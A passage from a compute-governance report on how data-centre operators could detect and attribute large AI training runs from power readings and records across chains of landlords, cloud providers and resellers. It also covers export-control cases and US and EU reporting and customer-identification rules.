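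The figures at full utilisation aren't strict upper limits, because servers seldom draw their rated maximum. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026) cites tests in which H100 servers rated at 10.2 kilowatts peaked at 8.4. At that power, the example run would use only 7.4 gigawatt-hours. If Equinix still divided by 10.2 kilowatts, it would infer too few servers and get 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP instead of 2.5 × 10²⁵.

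A whole-building meter causes an error in the other direction, because it includes cooling and electrical losses. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (Mughees, Li and colleagues, 2026) puts these at about 9 to 17 per cent of the total in a fairly efficient facility.

Vercellino and colleagues at the US National Laboratory of the Rockies also measured power themselves, ten times a second, on servers with four H100s each. The processors in each server have a combined rating of 3.52 kilowatts, and an idle server draws about 0.42 kilowatts. Sixteen servers training an image generator drew between 12 and 48 kilowatts, compared with a combined rating of 56. The team used these measurements to simulate a year at a 10-megawatt facility running training and fine-tuning jobs. Even with every server busy, the simulated facility drew only about 7.3 megawatts. An operator's estimate could therefore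 be far off if it were based on the power a customer had reserved instead of the energy the customer had used.

Energy readings can show when GPUs sit idle, which a cloud bill may not, because GPUs draw much less power when idle than when busy. If a developer left its rented GPUs idle for two weeks, its bill would stay the same but its energy use would fall by about a sixth.

### The energy cost of an operation

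Even a busy server doesn't always do the same amount of arithmetic with the same energy. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, studied how much computation an outside inspector could infer from a power meter. Their starting point is a simple sum:

energy = (energy per operation × number of operations) + overhead

The overhead is the energy the machine uses without doing any arithmetic. To calculate the number of operations from a meter reading, an inspector has to know both the overhead and the energy per operation, and both vary.

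Kimpson and colleagues measured between 0.79 and 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation on an A100, a range of about 25 to 1. Most of the difference came from the number format, since 32-bit arithmetic took roughly 13 times as much energy as 8-bit arithmetic.

Energy use also depended on the numbers being multiplied. Transistors use energy mainly when they switch, and multiplying zeros switches very few of them. Within a single 16-bit format, energy use ranged from 1.1 to 2.2 picojoules, mostly because of differences in these numbers. The overhead varied too. With no work running, the card drew between 63 and 96 watts, and the reading was highest just after a heavy job.

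Equinix could therefore know the chip, the number format and the exact energy used, and still be uncertain about the number of operations by up to a factor of two. The uncertainty would probably be smaller for ordinary training, because Kimpson and colleagues chose numbers to produce extreme results. They also tested only one GPU model and read its power from the chip's own sensor. They say it is an open question how to extend their calculation to a building full of GPUs.

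They conclude that energy alone is weak evidence against someone who is hiding computation. An inspector could get much stronger evidence by rerunning the declared work on its own hardware and measuring the energy it uses. But the inspector would also need to know the clock speed of the original chips, which affects their voltage and so their energy use, and nobody yet has a deployable way to check clock speed from outside.

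Energy readings can still expose a false declaration. At 8.4 kilowatts a server, 10²⁵ FLOP of 16-bit arithmetic on H100s would take about 3 gigawatt-hours even if the chips always ran at peak speed. If a developer declared that much training on H100s and the meter had recorded only 2 gigawatt-hours, the declaration would almost certainly be wrong.

### Why training has a rhythm

Average power does not reliably show what kind of work a server is doing. When Vercellino and colleagues had one of their servers answer a steady stream of requests, its power levelled off at about 2.8 kilowatts, or 80 per cent of its rating. A busy inference cluster can therefore draw as much power as a training cluster, but the two differ in how their power changes from one second to the next.

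In ordinary large-scale training, all the GPUs work in sync. They draw a lot of power while they process a batch, and less while they wait for one another's results to arrive over the network. No GPU can start the next step until the slowest has finished, so the dips happen across all the GPUs at once.

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) models the power draw of AI training as a cycle that repeats about once a second. In this model, the computing phase takes up 55 to 80 per cent of each cycle, and power drops by about 30 per cent between computing phases. The figures come from a model that Ko and Zhu published in 2025 to study how AI training affects electricity grids.

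During inference, a server's power usually fluctuates irregularly. Requests arrive at unpredictable times and need answers of different lengths, so the server continually adds new requests to its batch and removes finished ones. Nothing synchronizes these fluctuations across separate servers.

Whether servers' power draw changes in sync matters more as a cluster grows. If 512 servers dip at the same moment, the total dip is 512 times that of one server. If they fluctuate independently, most of the changes cancel out, and the typical fluctuation of the total is only about 23 times that of one server (the square root of 512).

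Vercellino and colleagues' measurements fit this explanation. When they fine-tuned a language model on 2, 4, 8 and 16 servers, the variation in power grew in proportion to the number of servers, as it should if the servers were working in step. Their measure also includes slower changes, such as pauses to evaluate the model, so it doesn't isolate the one-second cycle.

### Detecting the cycle from outside

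An overheating GPU or a congested network link can change the length of a training step, so a program looking for this cycle can't check just one fixed frequency. Kimpson and colleagues borrowed a method from sonar and gravitational-wave searches, which both track faint signals whose frequency drifts.

The program divides five minutes of power readings into overlapping 16-second pieces and calculates how strongly the power fluctuates at each frequency in each piece. It then searches for a sequence of strong frequencies, one from each piece, that doesn't jump too much between pieces. A training cycle that drifts in frequency still produces a high-scoring sequence, but the irregular fluctuations from inference don't.

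The test of the program used simulated power readings from a data centre where one large job, either training or inference, used 90 per cent of the AI workload's peak power. Small training and fine-tuning jobs shared the rest. If the developer made no effort to hide the training, the program detected at least 96 per cent of the large training runs, even when the cycle in their power use drifted a great deal. A simpler test for a fixed frequency detected 98 per cent of runs with a steady cycle but only 23 per cent of those with moderate drift.

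The program had a 1 per cent false-alarm rate for each five-minute period. A day has 288 such periods, so an operator that acted on each alarm separately would get about three false alarms a day from a facility with no large training run. Kimpson and colleagues avoid this by combining the evidence from successive periods. In 2,000 simulated days without a large training run, the combined test raised three false alarms in total.

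Ansari noted in April 2026 that no published study gave a false-alarm rate for detecting training from power readings, so these figures are among the first, although they come from a simulation.

The meter has to take samples often enough, and each sample has to cover a short enough time. The 96 per cent result assumes 20 samples a second, but the program did about as well with two. At one sample a second, detection fell to 33 per cent. Detection was still 94 per cent when the meter averaged its readings over half a second, but it fell to 32 per cent with averaging over a full second, because each average then included both the high and low parts of the cycle, which largely cancelled out.

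The example run would need a different setting, because its steps last about 8.3 seconds and the program looks for cycles of roughly 0.6 to 3.3 seconds. Kimpson and colleagues say an inspector could search for slower cycles by analysing longer pieces, since a 16-second piece would contain fewer than two of the example's steps. The meter could also take readings less often for slower steps. In principle, one reading every four seconds would be just enough to detect an 8.3-second cycle. Large models trained on large batches will often have steps that long, but Kimpson and colleagues haven't tested the program on them.

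### What a reading every 15 minutes still shows

Equinix's usual interval of 15 minutes is 1,800 times the longest averaging time that worked well in the simulation. At two samples a second, a meter would take about 12.4 million readings from each circuit during the 72 days, compared with Equinix's 6,912. At the slowest rate Kimpson and colleagues tried, one sample every two seconds, their program did no better than chance. No analysis of 15-minute readings could recover a cycle that repeats more than a hundred times between one reading and the next.

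Even so, the readings would give Equinix a good estimate of total energy. If power dipped by 30 per cent for about a third of each step, the mean of a day's 96 snapshots would typically be within 1.5 per cent of the true average, provided the snapshots weren't synchronised with the steps.

Equinix could see when the run started and ended, and whether power stayed steady in between. Mughees and colleagues describe training as a fairly constant load from hour to hour, whereas inference load tends to follow users' daily and weekly patterns. The example run should therefore show fairly constant power for 72 days.

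Steady power use may come from a popular inference service, and a daily pattern may come from a group of researchers training small models. In Vercellino and colleagues' simulations, the daily pattern in an inference facility became much weaker when its servers were busy 80 per cent of the time, because many of them were already at their limit. A simulated facility running many short training and fine-tuning jobs also had a daily pattern, because people submitted more jobs during the working day.

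Failures might provide a better clue, as they would in Oracle's switch counters. If each restart took 15 minutes, about one power reading would fall within each interruption in the example. If Equinix read all the circuits at about the same time, it would see power drop across the whole cage and then recover. An inference service would rarely show this pattern, but a large scientific simulation might, since its servers also depend on one another.

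### A probe on a single GPU

A much faster sensor close to the chip can pick up details that a building's meter would miss. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the supply cable of one NVIDIA H200 and took ten million samples a second. Unlike GPU counter readings, the probe's readings don't pass through a driver that the customer controls, because the probe belongs to the inspector and needs no software on the server.

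They recorded 930 five-second traces. 680 came from 17 language models, which they ran in four ways: inference, full fine-tuning, fine-tuning of a small set of added weights, and training that adds up several batches before each change to the weights. The other 250 came from 25 non-AI workloads, including an idle GPU. Their classifier first separated AI work from everything else, then training from inference. It was right 97 per cent of the time on models that weren't in its training data.

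Training stood out mainly when the GPU updated the model's weights, a step that inference doesn't have. Power briefly drops during the update because it moves a lot of data in and out of memory but involves relatively little arithmetic. The classifier used the shape of the signal rather than its strength, and it worked nearly as well when Gargiulo and Kulp kept only one sample in 256. That would still be about 39,000 samples a second, far more than a billing meter needs.

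The probe and the facility meter measure different signals. The probe responds only to changes faster than about 34 times a second, so it can't directly measure a one-second cycle or a GPU's total energy use. With only one GPU, there was also no network exchange to wait for. Kimpson and colleagues found that the training cycle on a single A100 changed its power by only a few watts out of about 370.

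The experiment doesn't show what a probe could detect in a 512-server cluster. Gargiulo and Kulp used models of 4 to 21 billion parameters, much smaller than the example's 140 billion, and they say they still need to test other devices and chip designs. The H100s in the example also sit directly on a shared circuit board, so they have no individual supply cables to clamp. A cloud or bare-metal provider owns its servers and could look for another place to attach a probe, but a colocation operator would need permission to open a customer's servers.

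### What could mislead the operator

The evidence for detection at a facility meter comes entirely from simulations. Ko and Zhu based their model of training on published measurements, but they couldn't check it closely against real facilities, whose owners keep such data private. Kimpson and colleagues had to build the inference model themselves and haven't compared it with measured power. They plan to test real multi-GPU training with an external meter but don't yet have the hardware. If real inference is more regular than in their model, the false-alarm rate could be much higher than 1 per cent.

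Some work other than training also repeats regularly. Kimpson and colleagues simulated several such loads, including a non-AI program with a cycle similar to training and an inference service whose requests came in regular bursts. The classifiers they tried labelled nearly all of these as training. Bulk inference jobs, in which servers process one large batch after another, might be mislabelled in the same way. A positive result shows that the machines are working in a regular cycle, but the operator would need other evidence, such as a job description or network traffic, to identify the work.

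Power readings are harder to interpret when several customers share one meter. In the simulation, the program still found the main training run when that run used only a fifth of the AI workload's peak power. But the rest of the workload was smaller training and fine-tuning jobs, so the test doesn't show how well the program would detect one tenant's training among other tenants' inference. The program also can't determine which tenant a cycle belongs to or how large that tenant's model is. A colocation operator could avoid much of this difficulty by using its meters on individual circuits, each of which serves one customer.

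A developer can also change how it trains to avoid detection. Both teams found that this can lower the detection rate, but that the most effective methods slow training or increase the computing needed to produce an equally good model. Their estimates of these effects come from small experiments, so the effects could be quite different for a frontier developer.

Batteries can hide the cycle even when nobody intends them to. Sudden swings of several megawatts can disturb the grid, so operators have good reason to smooth them. Mughees and colleagues explain that small energy stores in the racks, uninterruptible power supplies (the batteries that keep a building running during an outage) and larger storage systems can all absorb part of the change. A battery that released energy while the GPUs were computing and recharged while they waited could leave a nearly flat load on the grid side.

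Kimpson and colleagues suggest putting the meter between the battery and the GPUs, or measuring the battery itself, which would charge and discharge in time with the training. Equinix's panel meters are probably already between the building's own batteries and the GPUs, because they measure the circuits that lead to the cabinets. But if a customer installed a battery inside a cabinet, it would be between the meter and the GPUs.

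Readings from the grid connection alone can also mislead when a facility switches to backup power, because the meter shows a sudden stop even if the servers keep running. In July 2026, a fault on a transmission line in northern Virginia led data centres to disconnect more than 3 gigawatts of load, according to Mughees and colleagues. Smoothing is less of a problem for the energy estimate, because a battery must draw all the energy it later supplies, plus a little that it loses as heat.

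## When several operators each see part of one workload

A training run often involves more than one operator. One company may own the building, another the servers, and a third may sell the use of those servers to a developer that never deals with the first two.

### From a landlord to CoreWeave to Microsoft

CoreWeave has 43 data centres with more than 850 megawatts of active power, according to its *2025 Annual Report*. Other companies own many of the buildings. For example, in June 2024 the bitcoin-mining company Core Scientific, which was converting some of its sites for AI, announced 12-year contracts to house CoreWeave's servers.

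Microsoft accounted for 62 per cent of CoreWeave's $1.92 billion revenue in 2024, and an unnamed company for another 15 per cent, according to the filing CoreWeave made before selling shares to the public (Fortune, 2025). Microsoft sells computing power to its own customers through its cloud service, Azure. The revenue figures don't show how much of CoreWeave's capacity Microsoft resold, how much it used itself, or which buildings the servers were in.

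Suppose the developer in the example rents 512 GPU virtual machines from Azure, and Microsoft supplies them from CoreWeave servers in a Core Scientific building. Each company would have a different part of the picture:

| Company | Its customer | What it can see of the run | What it knows about the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core Scientific | CoreWeave | Power, cooling, deliveries and visits | Probably nothing |
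| CoreWeave | Microsoft | Which servers Microsoft has, their faults and their network traffic | Probably nothing, unless Microsoft passes on the name |
| Microsoft | The developer | Which virtual machines the developer has, and for how long | Name, billing details and the addresses it logs in from |

Core Scientific would have trouble even isolating the run. CoreWeave's sites average about 20 megawatts, so the 5.2-megawatt run would use about a quarter of a typical site's power. If Core Scientific measured only the whole site, the run's power would be mixed with the power used by CoreWeave's other work. A program like Kimpson and colleagues' might still pick out the run, but it would need about two readings a second.

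CoreWeave could see much more. It could tell from its switches that 512 servers were exchanging data constantly and stopping together when one failed, and it might reasonably conclude that they were training a large model. But if a regulator asked whose model it was, CoreWeave could only name Microsoft, which would be misleading because Microsoft also trains its own models.

A chain can also leave both operators without readings that one of them would normally have. If Microsoft leased the servers without CoreWeave's cluster management and installed its own hypervisor, CoreWeave would lose its GPU readings. Microsoft wouldn't necessarily gain them, because passthrough gives the developer's virtual machine the counters. The developer might then be the only party that knew how heavily the GPUs were used.

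If the developer rents a managed cluster directly from CoreWeave, that one company has the name on the contract, the job queue and the GPU readings. CoreWeave says nine of the ten leading model providers use its cloud.

Even then, the customer named in the contract may be acting for someone else. A contractor could train a model for a client, or a subsidiary could rent servers for its parent. The Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) advises companies to ask both who the contractual customer is and who ultimately benefits from the computing.

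### Shenzhen University's AWS account

In 2024 Reuters reviewed more than 50 tender documents on public Chinese databases and found that at least 11 Chinese organisations had sought access to restricted American technology or to cloud services (VOA, *Chinese entities turn to Amazon cloud, rivals to access US chips, AI*). Four of them named AWS as the provider, and all four went through Chinese intermediaries.

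Shenzhen University, one of the four, spent 200,000 yuan (about $28,000) on an AWS account to use servers with NVIDIA A100 and H100 chips, according to a tender document from March 2024. The United States had banned exports of both chips to China. The university got the service through Yunda Technology, and the document didn't specify which project it was for.

Yunda's exact role is unclear. It might have opened the account in its own name and given the university the password, or it might only have handled payment for an account in the university's name. In the first case, AWS's records could list Yunda as the customer and omit the university. Reuters did not report what AWS knew about the final user. The university and Yunda did not respond to Reuters, NVIDIA declined to comment, and AWS said it "complies with all applicable U.S. laws".

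The purchase was apparently lawful. Reuters reported that US rules covered exports and transfers of goods, software and technology, but not access to a chip through the cloud. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that administers US export controls, had advised that providing computing capacity wasn't subject to its regulations, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

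The account's size would have given AWS little reason to notice it. At $3 per GPU-hour, $28,000 buys about 9,300 hours, enough to run 55 GPUs for a week. Even H100s running at their 16-bit peak could perform only about 3.3 × 10²² FLOP in that time, roughly 1/300 of the EU threshold. The account was interesting because of who the customer was, so a scheme that looked for the largest customers would have missed it.

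Reuters also found that a different university wanted far more computing power. An institute of the University of Science and Technology of China sought to rent 500 cloud servers with eight A100s each, or 4,000 GPUs, almost as many as in the example run. Over 72 days at 40 per cent utilisation, they would perform about 3.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under a third of the threshold. A procurement document named the supplier, Hefei Advanced Computing Center Operation Management, but not the cloud provider, which Reuters couldn't identify. The public therefore knew the user and the intermediary but not the host. The document didn't rule out that the servers were in China. The United States put the university on its Entity List, which restricts exports to named organisations, in May 2024, a month after the document appeared.

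Tender documents can also overstate what happened. Zhejiang Lab, a research institute, said in one document that it intended to buy 184,000 yuan of AWS services for its language model. It later told Reuters that it hadn't made the purchase, and Reuters couldn't establish whether it had.

### Chinese customers and servers in Southeast Asia

The Shenzhen case came to light through the user's paperwork. In a 2025 case, the Wall Street Journal instead traced the hardware, 32 racks of NVIDIA's GB200 systems with about 2,300 GPUs, through a series of sales. NVIDIA sold the chips to Aivres, a Californian server maker, which sold the racks to the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison for about $100 million, according to PC Gamer. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that develops AI for finance and health, then gained access to them.

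According to Tom's Hardware, a company in Jakarta operated the chips and INF Tech gained access from there, although PC Gamer says the chips reached China. The difference matters because shipping them to China would have required a licence, whereas lawyers considered the rental legal.

These servers could have handled a large training run. At 40 per cent of the B200's 16-bit peak, they would have completed the example run in about 56 days. The reports don't establish what INF Tech used them for.

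Indosat reportedly had INF Tech lined up as a customer before it bought the racks, so the host knew at least the name of the company that would use its machines. NVIDIA sold to Aivres, which sold to Indosat, and neither seller's records would necessarily have mentioned INF Tech.

The official record is fuller for Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rented out NVIDIA servers. According to NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal*, Bloomberg's review of trade records found that Megaspeed had bought about $4.6 billion of NVIDIA equipment, and The Next Web reported that it rented much of this to the Chinese company Alibaba. US authorities suspected that Megaspeed had also routed restricted chips to buyers in China, and they opened an investigation in 2024.

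The investigators had to gather evidence from both the supplier and the buyer. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026) reports that in May 2025 they asked NVIDIA for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. The next month, NVIDIA put Megaspeed on its internal "no-sell" list, and US and Singaporean officials inspected Megaspeed on site and interviewed its chief executive.

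In November 2026 the Commerce Department added seven companies to the Entity List, including Megaspeed and Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba. It cited a "significant risk of these entities being or becoming involved in the diversion" of advanced chips. The department didn't state in the rule that any diversion took place, as Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out. At the time, the Justice Department had a criminal investigation open but hadn't charged Megaspeed. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Alibaba called the listing "erroneous" and said that Apex had never diverted restricted chips.

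NVIDIA's sales records alone couldn't show whether Megaspeed installed its servers in Malaysia and rented them to Alibaba, as it reportedly did, or sent them on to China, as investigators suspected. A landlord could help, because it would know whether a hall that was supposed to hold thousands of GPUs was drawing the right amount of power. But its power readings wouldn't show whether Alibaba or someone else was logged in.

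### Whether renting abroad was legal

The legality of these rentals is less settled than it seemed at the time. A BIS rule from October 2023 prohibited exporting advanced chips to other countries if they were "for an entity" with headquarters in China. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), the rule didn't expressly address renting out the chips' computing power, so Chinese companies appeared to be free to rent it.

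In November 2026 BIS issued a rule restricting such rentals and said that the 2023 rule already covered some of them. In its view, the 2023 rule required a licence for chips if a Chinese company was the main remote user of a data centre, with more than half of its total computing. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls BIS's claims about earlier deployments "contestable".

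If BIS is right, some rentals that lawyers considered legal in 2025 may not have been. Applying the test to INF Tech would require knowing both who ultimately owned the customer and what share of the data centre's computing it used. A sales team might know the first and an engineer the second. In a longer chain, the sales team and the engineer might work for different companies in different countries.

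Local law didn't necessarily require a host to find out. In June 2025, Malaysia's trade ministry said that servers with NVIDIA chips weren't controlled goods under Malaysian law and that data centres were "free to make their own commercial decisions", according to Fortune (2025). The ministry also said that evading export controls was illegal and that it would help other governments monitor trade in sensitive goods.

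Malaysia has since become stricter about both the machines and their users. Its trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). NextShark reports that Malaysia also plans to tell data centres not to host or serve the seven companies on the US list. As described, the disclosures would show how much hardware a site had and how much electricity it used, but not whether a Chinese company was renting the hardware through a firm that wasn't on the list.

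### The records that would have to meet

To connect a training run to its user, someone has to match a measurement of specific machines to a customer's contract. The measurement is usually filed under a location, such as a circuit, a rack or a switch port, and the contract under a name. An allocation record links the two by showing who had which machines and when.

In the Microsoft example, each company would hold part of that link. Core Scientific knows which circuit feeds each cabinet. CoreWeave knows which servers are in the cabinet and that it leased them to Microsoft. Only Microsoft knows that it assigned those servers to the developer from, say, 3 March to 14 May. If Microsoft had leased 20,000 GPUs for several years, CoreWeave's contract would look the same before, during and after those 72 days.

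For a run as large as the example, the two companies might not need to match individual servers. CoreWeave's network readings could show a group of 512 servers starting to work together on 3 March and stopping on 14 May. Microsoft would probably have few customers that rented 512 eight-GPU machines on the first date and returned them on the second. This wouldn't work for an account as small as Shenzhen University's, because thousands of customers might use a few dozen GPUs in the same week.

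The companies also wouldn't have to share all their records with each other. Microsoft could give CoreWeave a code for each end customer and keep the names to itself. CoreWeave could then add up the machine time under each code, and an authority with the legal power to do so could ask Microsoft for the name behind a large total. This would work only if Microsoft had checked who the customer was.

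The same user can also be hard to recognise across separate providers. If the developer in the example trained for 18 days with each of four companies, none of them could calculate a ceiling above 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, although together they would have supplied the whole run. The developer would have to move its two-terabyte checkpoint three times, which would take about 27 minutes each time at 10 gigabits a second. Setting up four clusters would take far more work than moving the checkpoint. To calculate the run's total compute, an investigator would need records from all four companies and a way to tell that they had the same customer. Matching the customer would be harder if the developer used a different reseller each time.

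### Why the records stay apart

Companies in a chain have commercial reasons not to share information. CoreWeave sells directly to AI developers, so if Microsoft told it which developers were using CoreWeave's servers, CoreWeave might approach them. The developers may also want to keep the size and timing of their training runs from competitors. Even the filing that disclosed Microsoft's share of CoreWeave's revenue did not name the second-largest customer.

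Confidentiality clauses turn these preferences into obligations. They usually make an exception for legal orders, as Equinix's contract template does, so they don't necessarily stop an investigator who already knows which company to ask. But they discourage a landlord and a reseller from comparing records on their own initiative, and a comparison might be what reveals a reason to investigate.

In early 2026, cloud providers had no binding obligation to verify their customers or to share what they knew with the US government, according to *Closing the Remote Access Loop* in Issues in Science and Technology. The article, by a fellow at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argues for such an obligation and notes that the Shenzhen purchase came to light only because journalists combed through procurement documents. Under the BIS rule of November 2026, chip sellers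 are now expected to obtain information about the customers of foreign data centres.

Lenders may also learn who the final user is. CNA's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to Southeast Asia*, a Financial Times report, describes a Singaporean cloud company, Aolani, that planned to lease computing power to ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. After the new rule, some bankers stopped issuing about $500 million of credit for the project. Aolani and ByteDance didn't respond to requests for comment. Lenders want to know who will pay the rent, so a loan file may name both the host and the user. But it would describe the servers, not what anyone ran on them.

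Records also expire at different times. Equinix's customer portal keeps power readings for 12 months and AWS's monitoring service keeps its statistics for 15 months, while companies usually keep contracts and invoices for years for tax and accounting. An investigator who arrives two years after a run may therefore find out who rented the servers but not what load they carried. The Megaspeed investigation began in 2024, and the listing came in November 2026. By then, a landlord with a 12-month limit would have deleted its power readings from 2024 unless someone had asked it to keep them.

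## Which arrangements the reporting and customer-identification rules reach

A law requiring operators to keep these records and hand them over would work only if its definitions covered the company that holds the records. American and European rules define that company differently, and the differences matter most for colocation.

### The 2024 proposal for American cloud companies

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to identify their foreign customers and report those customers' large training runs. The proposal, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), applies to "infrastructure as a service", which it defines as a product that supplies processing, storage, networks or other basic computing resources on which customers can run software they choose. Customers typically control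 the operating system but not most of the hardware.

The definition explicitly includes virtual machines and "dedicated" servers, with bare metal as the example. It also includes "managed" products, where the provider handles some configuration or maintenance. A SageMaker training job probably qualifies because the customer supplies its own program, even though AWS runs the operating system. Hosted fine-tuning fits the definition less well because the provider's program does the training.

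Colocation most likely falls outside the proposal, although the proposal doesn't exclude it by name. BIS explains that the definition covers services in which the customer "does not manage or control the underlying hardware", whereas a colocation operator sells space and power. In one of the proposal's worked examples, an American company trains a model for a foreign client on machines co-located in a third company's building. The company doing the training has to report it, and the example assigns no duty to the building's owner.

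Nobody would have to report the run if the developer in the example were a foreign company that installed its own 512 servers at an Equinix site in the United States. Equinix wouldn't be renting computers to the developer, and the developer wouldn't be an American cloud provider. If Equinix sold the developer its Managed Private Cloud instead, Equinix would probably come under the rule.

The proposal also doesn't cover American developers training models for themselves, whichever arrangement they use. Its definition of American providers excludes foreign subsidiaries of American cloud companies, so a subsidiary running a data centre in Malaysia could fall outside the proposal.

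To identify customers, providers would collect each customer's name, address, payment details, email address, telephone number and the IP addresses it uses. They would then verify the identity of foreign customers and of any foreign individual who controls a customer or owns at least 25 per cent of it. They would keep these records for at least two years after the account closed or the customer last used it. Foreign resellers would have to run similar checks. For example, if Yunda Technology held the AWS account that Shenzhen University used, Yunda would have had to verify the university.

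### When a provider would have to report a run

Providers would have to report a training run once they had "knowledge" of it. BIS defines knowledge to include awareness of a high probability, and an investigator could infer that awareness from a provider's conscious disregard or wilful avoidance of the facts. A provider that avoided looking at its own rental records might therefore still have knowledge in the legal sense.

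Some of the worked examples involve no technical monitoring. In one, a foreign company signs an agreement to train a model whose specifications already meet the reporting conditions. In another, an American company invests in a foreign one, partly in computing credits, and has reason to believe that the foreign company will use the credits to train such a model. A salesperson could have the necessary knowledge in either case.

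The proposal left the technical conditions for the department to announce later. Until then, Executive Order 14110, President Biden's 2023 order on AI, set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations and minimums for the cluster's size and speed. AWS could tell from the customer's bill alone that the example run was below this threshold, because even if all 4,096 GPUs ran at their peak 8-bit speed for 72 days, they would perform only about 5 × 10²⁵ operations.

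With ten times as many GPUs, the run would total about 10²⁶ operations at 40 per cent utilisation. As at the EU threshold, AWS might suspect a reportable run without knowing whether it had crossed the threshold. An order for 40,960 H100s might be enough to show a high probability that the run would cross it, especially if the developer had mentioned its plans to a salesperson.

The report would have needed more than the customer's name:

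| Item in the report | What the provider has | What it may lack |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's identity, owners and payment details | Account records | The real user, if a contractor or reseller holds the account |
| Model of accelerator | Allocation records | Nothing |
| Expected start and completion dates | Job records on a managed service; rental dates on virtual machines and bare metal | The dates of the run itself, if the rental lasts longer |
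| Estimated number of operations | A ceiling from chip-hours, or a better estimate from training logs or tensor-core readings | Utilisation, on most virtual machines and empty bare-metal servers |
| Measures to protect the model's weights | Details of its own security | The developer's policies |
| Unauthorised access to weights or source code in the past four years | Incidents on its own systems | Incidents elsewhere |

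The provider would have 15 days to file, so its report on a 72-day run would usually describe what the developer planned to do. The provider could ask the developer for missing information, but it would also have to certify that the report was "true, correct, and complete". On a virtual machine, that could mean certifying an operation count that only the developer could check.

None of this is in force. President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, which removed the basis for the training reports. The customer-identification rules for American providers are based on an older order, which he signed in January 2021, but the department hasn't put them into effect.

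### What chip sellers should ask cloud providers and data centres

The Commerce Department has since concentrated on the chips. In May 2025, its Bureau of Industry and Security published *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*, which lists warning signs that chips may be on their way to a forbidden user. The guidance is mainly for companies that sell or export chips. Cloud providers and data centres appear in it largely as customers whom the seller should question.

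It is a warning sign if a cloud provider can't or won't affirm that its users are not headquartered in China, or if a data centre can't or won't affirm that it has enough power, cooling and space to run the chips. Thousands of GPUs shipped to a building that can't power them may be going somewhere else.

The guidance therefore covers colocation, which the 2024 proposal apparently didn't. It advises sellers to get a written statement from the data centre that the chips' user is authorised to operate there and that the site can run the servers. Equinix could easily provide this statement for the example run, because it would have a contract with the developer and would have agreed to supply the 5.2 megawatts. Under the guidance, sellers should preferably also visit the site or have an independent auditor confirm the statement.

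BIS says data centres that can run more than 10 megawatts of servers with advanced chips deserve extra scrutiny. Ten megawatts is enough for about 7,800 H100s, which could complete the example run in about 38 days. The threshold applies to the site's capacity, so the example run would attract this scrutiny in a large data centre but might not in a small one.

Sellers should request a statement from cloud providers that is harder to give. It attests that the provider isn't giving companies headquartered in China, or in other countries under American arms embargoes, access to the chips for training AI models. A provider with no such customers can sign without looking at anyone's workload, but one with Chinese customers who say they only run finished models has to tell training from inference. CoreWeave could do this fairly well from the job queue on a managed cluster. AWS would have much less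 information about an EC2 customer that hadn't installed the monitoring agent.

Giving chips already in a data centre a new user or purpose may also require a licence, if the cloud provider knows that the chips will train a model for a Chinese company and that the model will serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. The guidance warns companies not to "self-blind" to avoid licence requirements. The law firm A&O Shearman notes that the department's earlier rules and guidance mentioned only American cloud providers, whereas this guidance refers specifically to foreign ones.

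The guidance doesn't require regular reports about training. Its questions come mostly at the time of sale, and a seller normally can't see how a data centre's customers have changed two years later. The BIS rule of November 2026 goes further by restricting the rentals themselves.

### The Remote Access Security Act

A bill in Congress, the *Remote Access Security Act*, would amend the main American export-control law to give the department explicit authority to regulate a foreign person's access to a controlled chip over a network. The U.S. House of Representatives passed it on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, according to The Lobby News' bill-tracking page, *Remote Access Security Act*. It then went to the Senate banking committee.

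The Senate still hadn't passed the bill by late 2026. Several lawmakers wanted to attach it and other chip bills to the annual defence bill, according to a Reuters report in The Standard from shortly after the November rule, *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

The bill defines remote access as access through a network connection from somewhere other than where the chip is. It lists the internet and cloud computing services only as examples of such a connection, so it could cover all four arrangements. A foreign developer that logged in from abroad to its own servers at Equinix would be using the chips remotely, as it would if it rented them from AWS, but its engineers would not be if they worked inside the building.

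It is less clear whether Equinix would be responsible. The bill would let the department regulate and penalise both providers and users of remote access. A cloud company plainly provides access to its machines. Equinix supplies the building and perhaps a cross-connect, while the developer sets up its own log-in, so the department would probably have to specify by regulation whether that counts as providing remote access.

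The bill creates no reporting duty and sets no computing threshold. The department would decide later what records to demand. To enforce a ban on Chinese users, cloud providers would mainly need to know who was behind each account. Colocation operators would need to know who was logging in to equipment they don't monitor.

According to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule*, NVIDIA has already warned chip buyers about the legal risks the bill could create and said it will no longer sell to those that rent more than half of their GPUs to Chinese companies. A provider that knows where its customers are headquartered can calculate this share from its allocation records, without knowing what the GPUs are doing.

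### European energy reports

The European Union's energy-efficiency law already requires operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment to report every year on how the site performs. That threshold is low for AI, since about 49 of the example's 512 servers would reach it. The law covers both cloud companies' own data centres and colocation sites, so any of the four arrangements could be in a building whose operator has to report.

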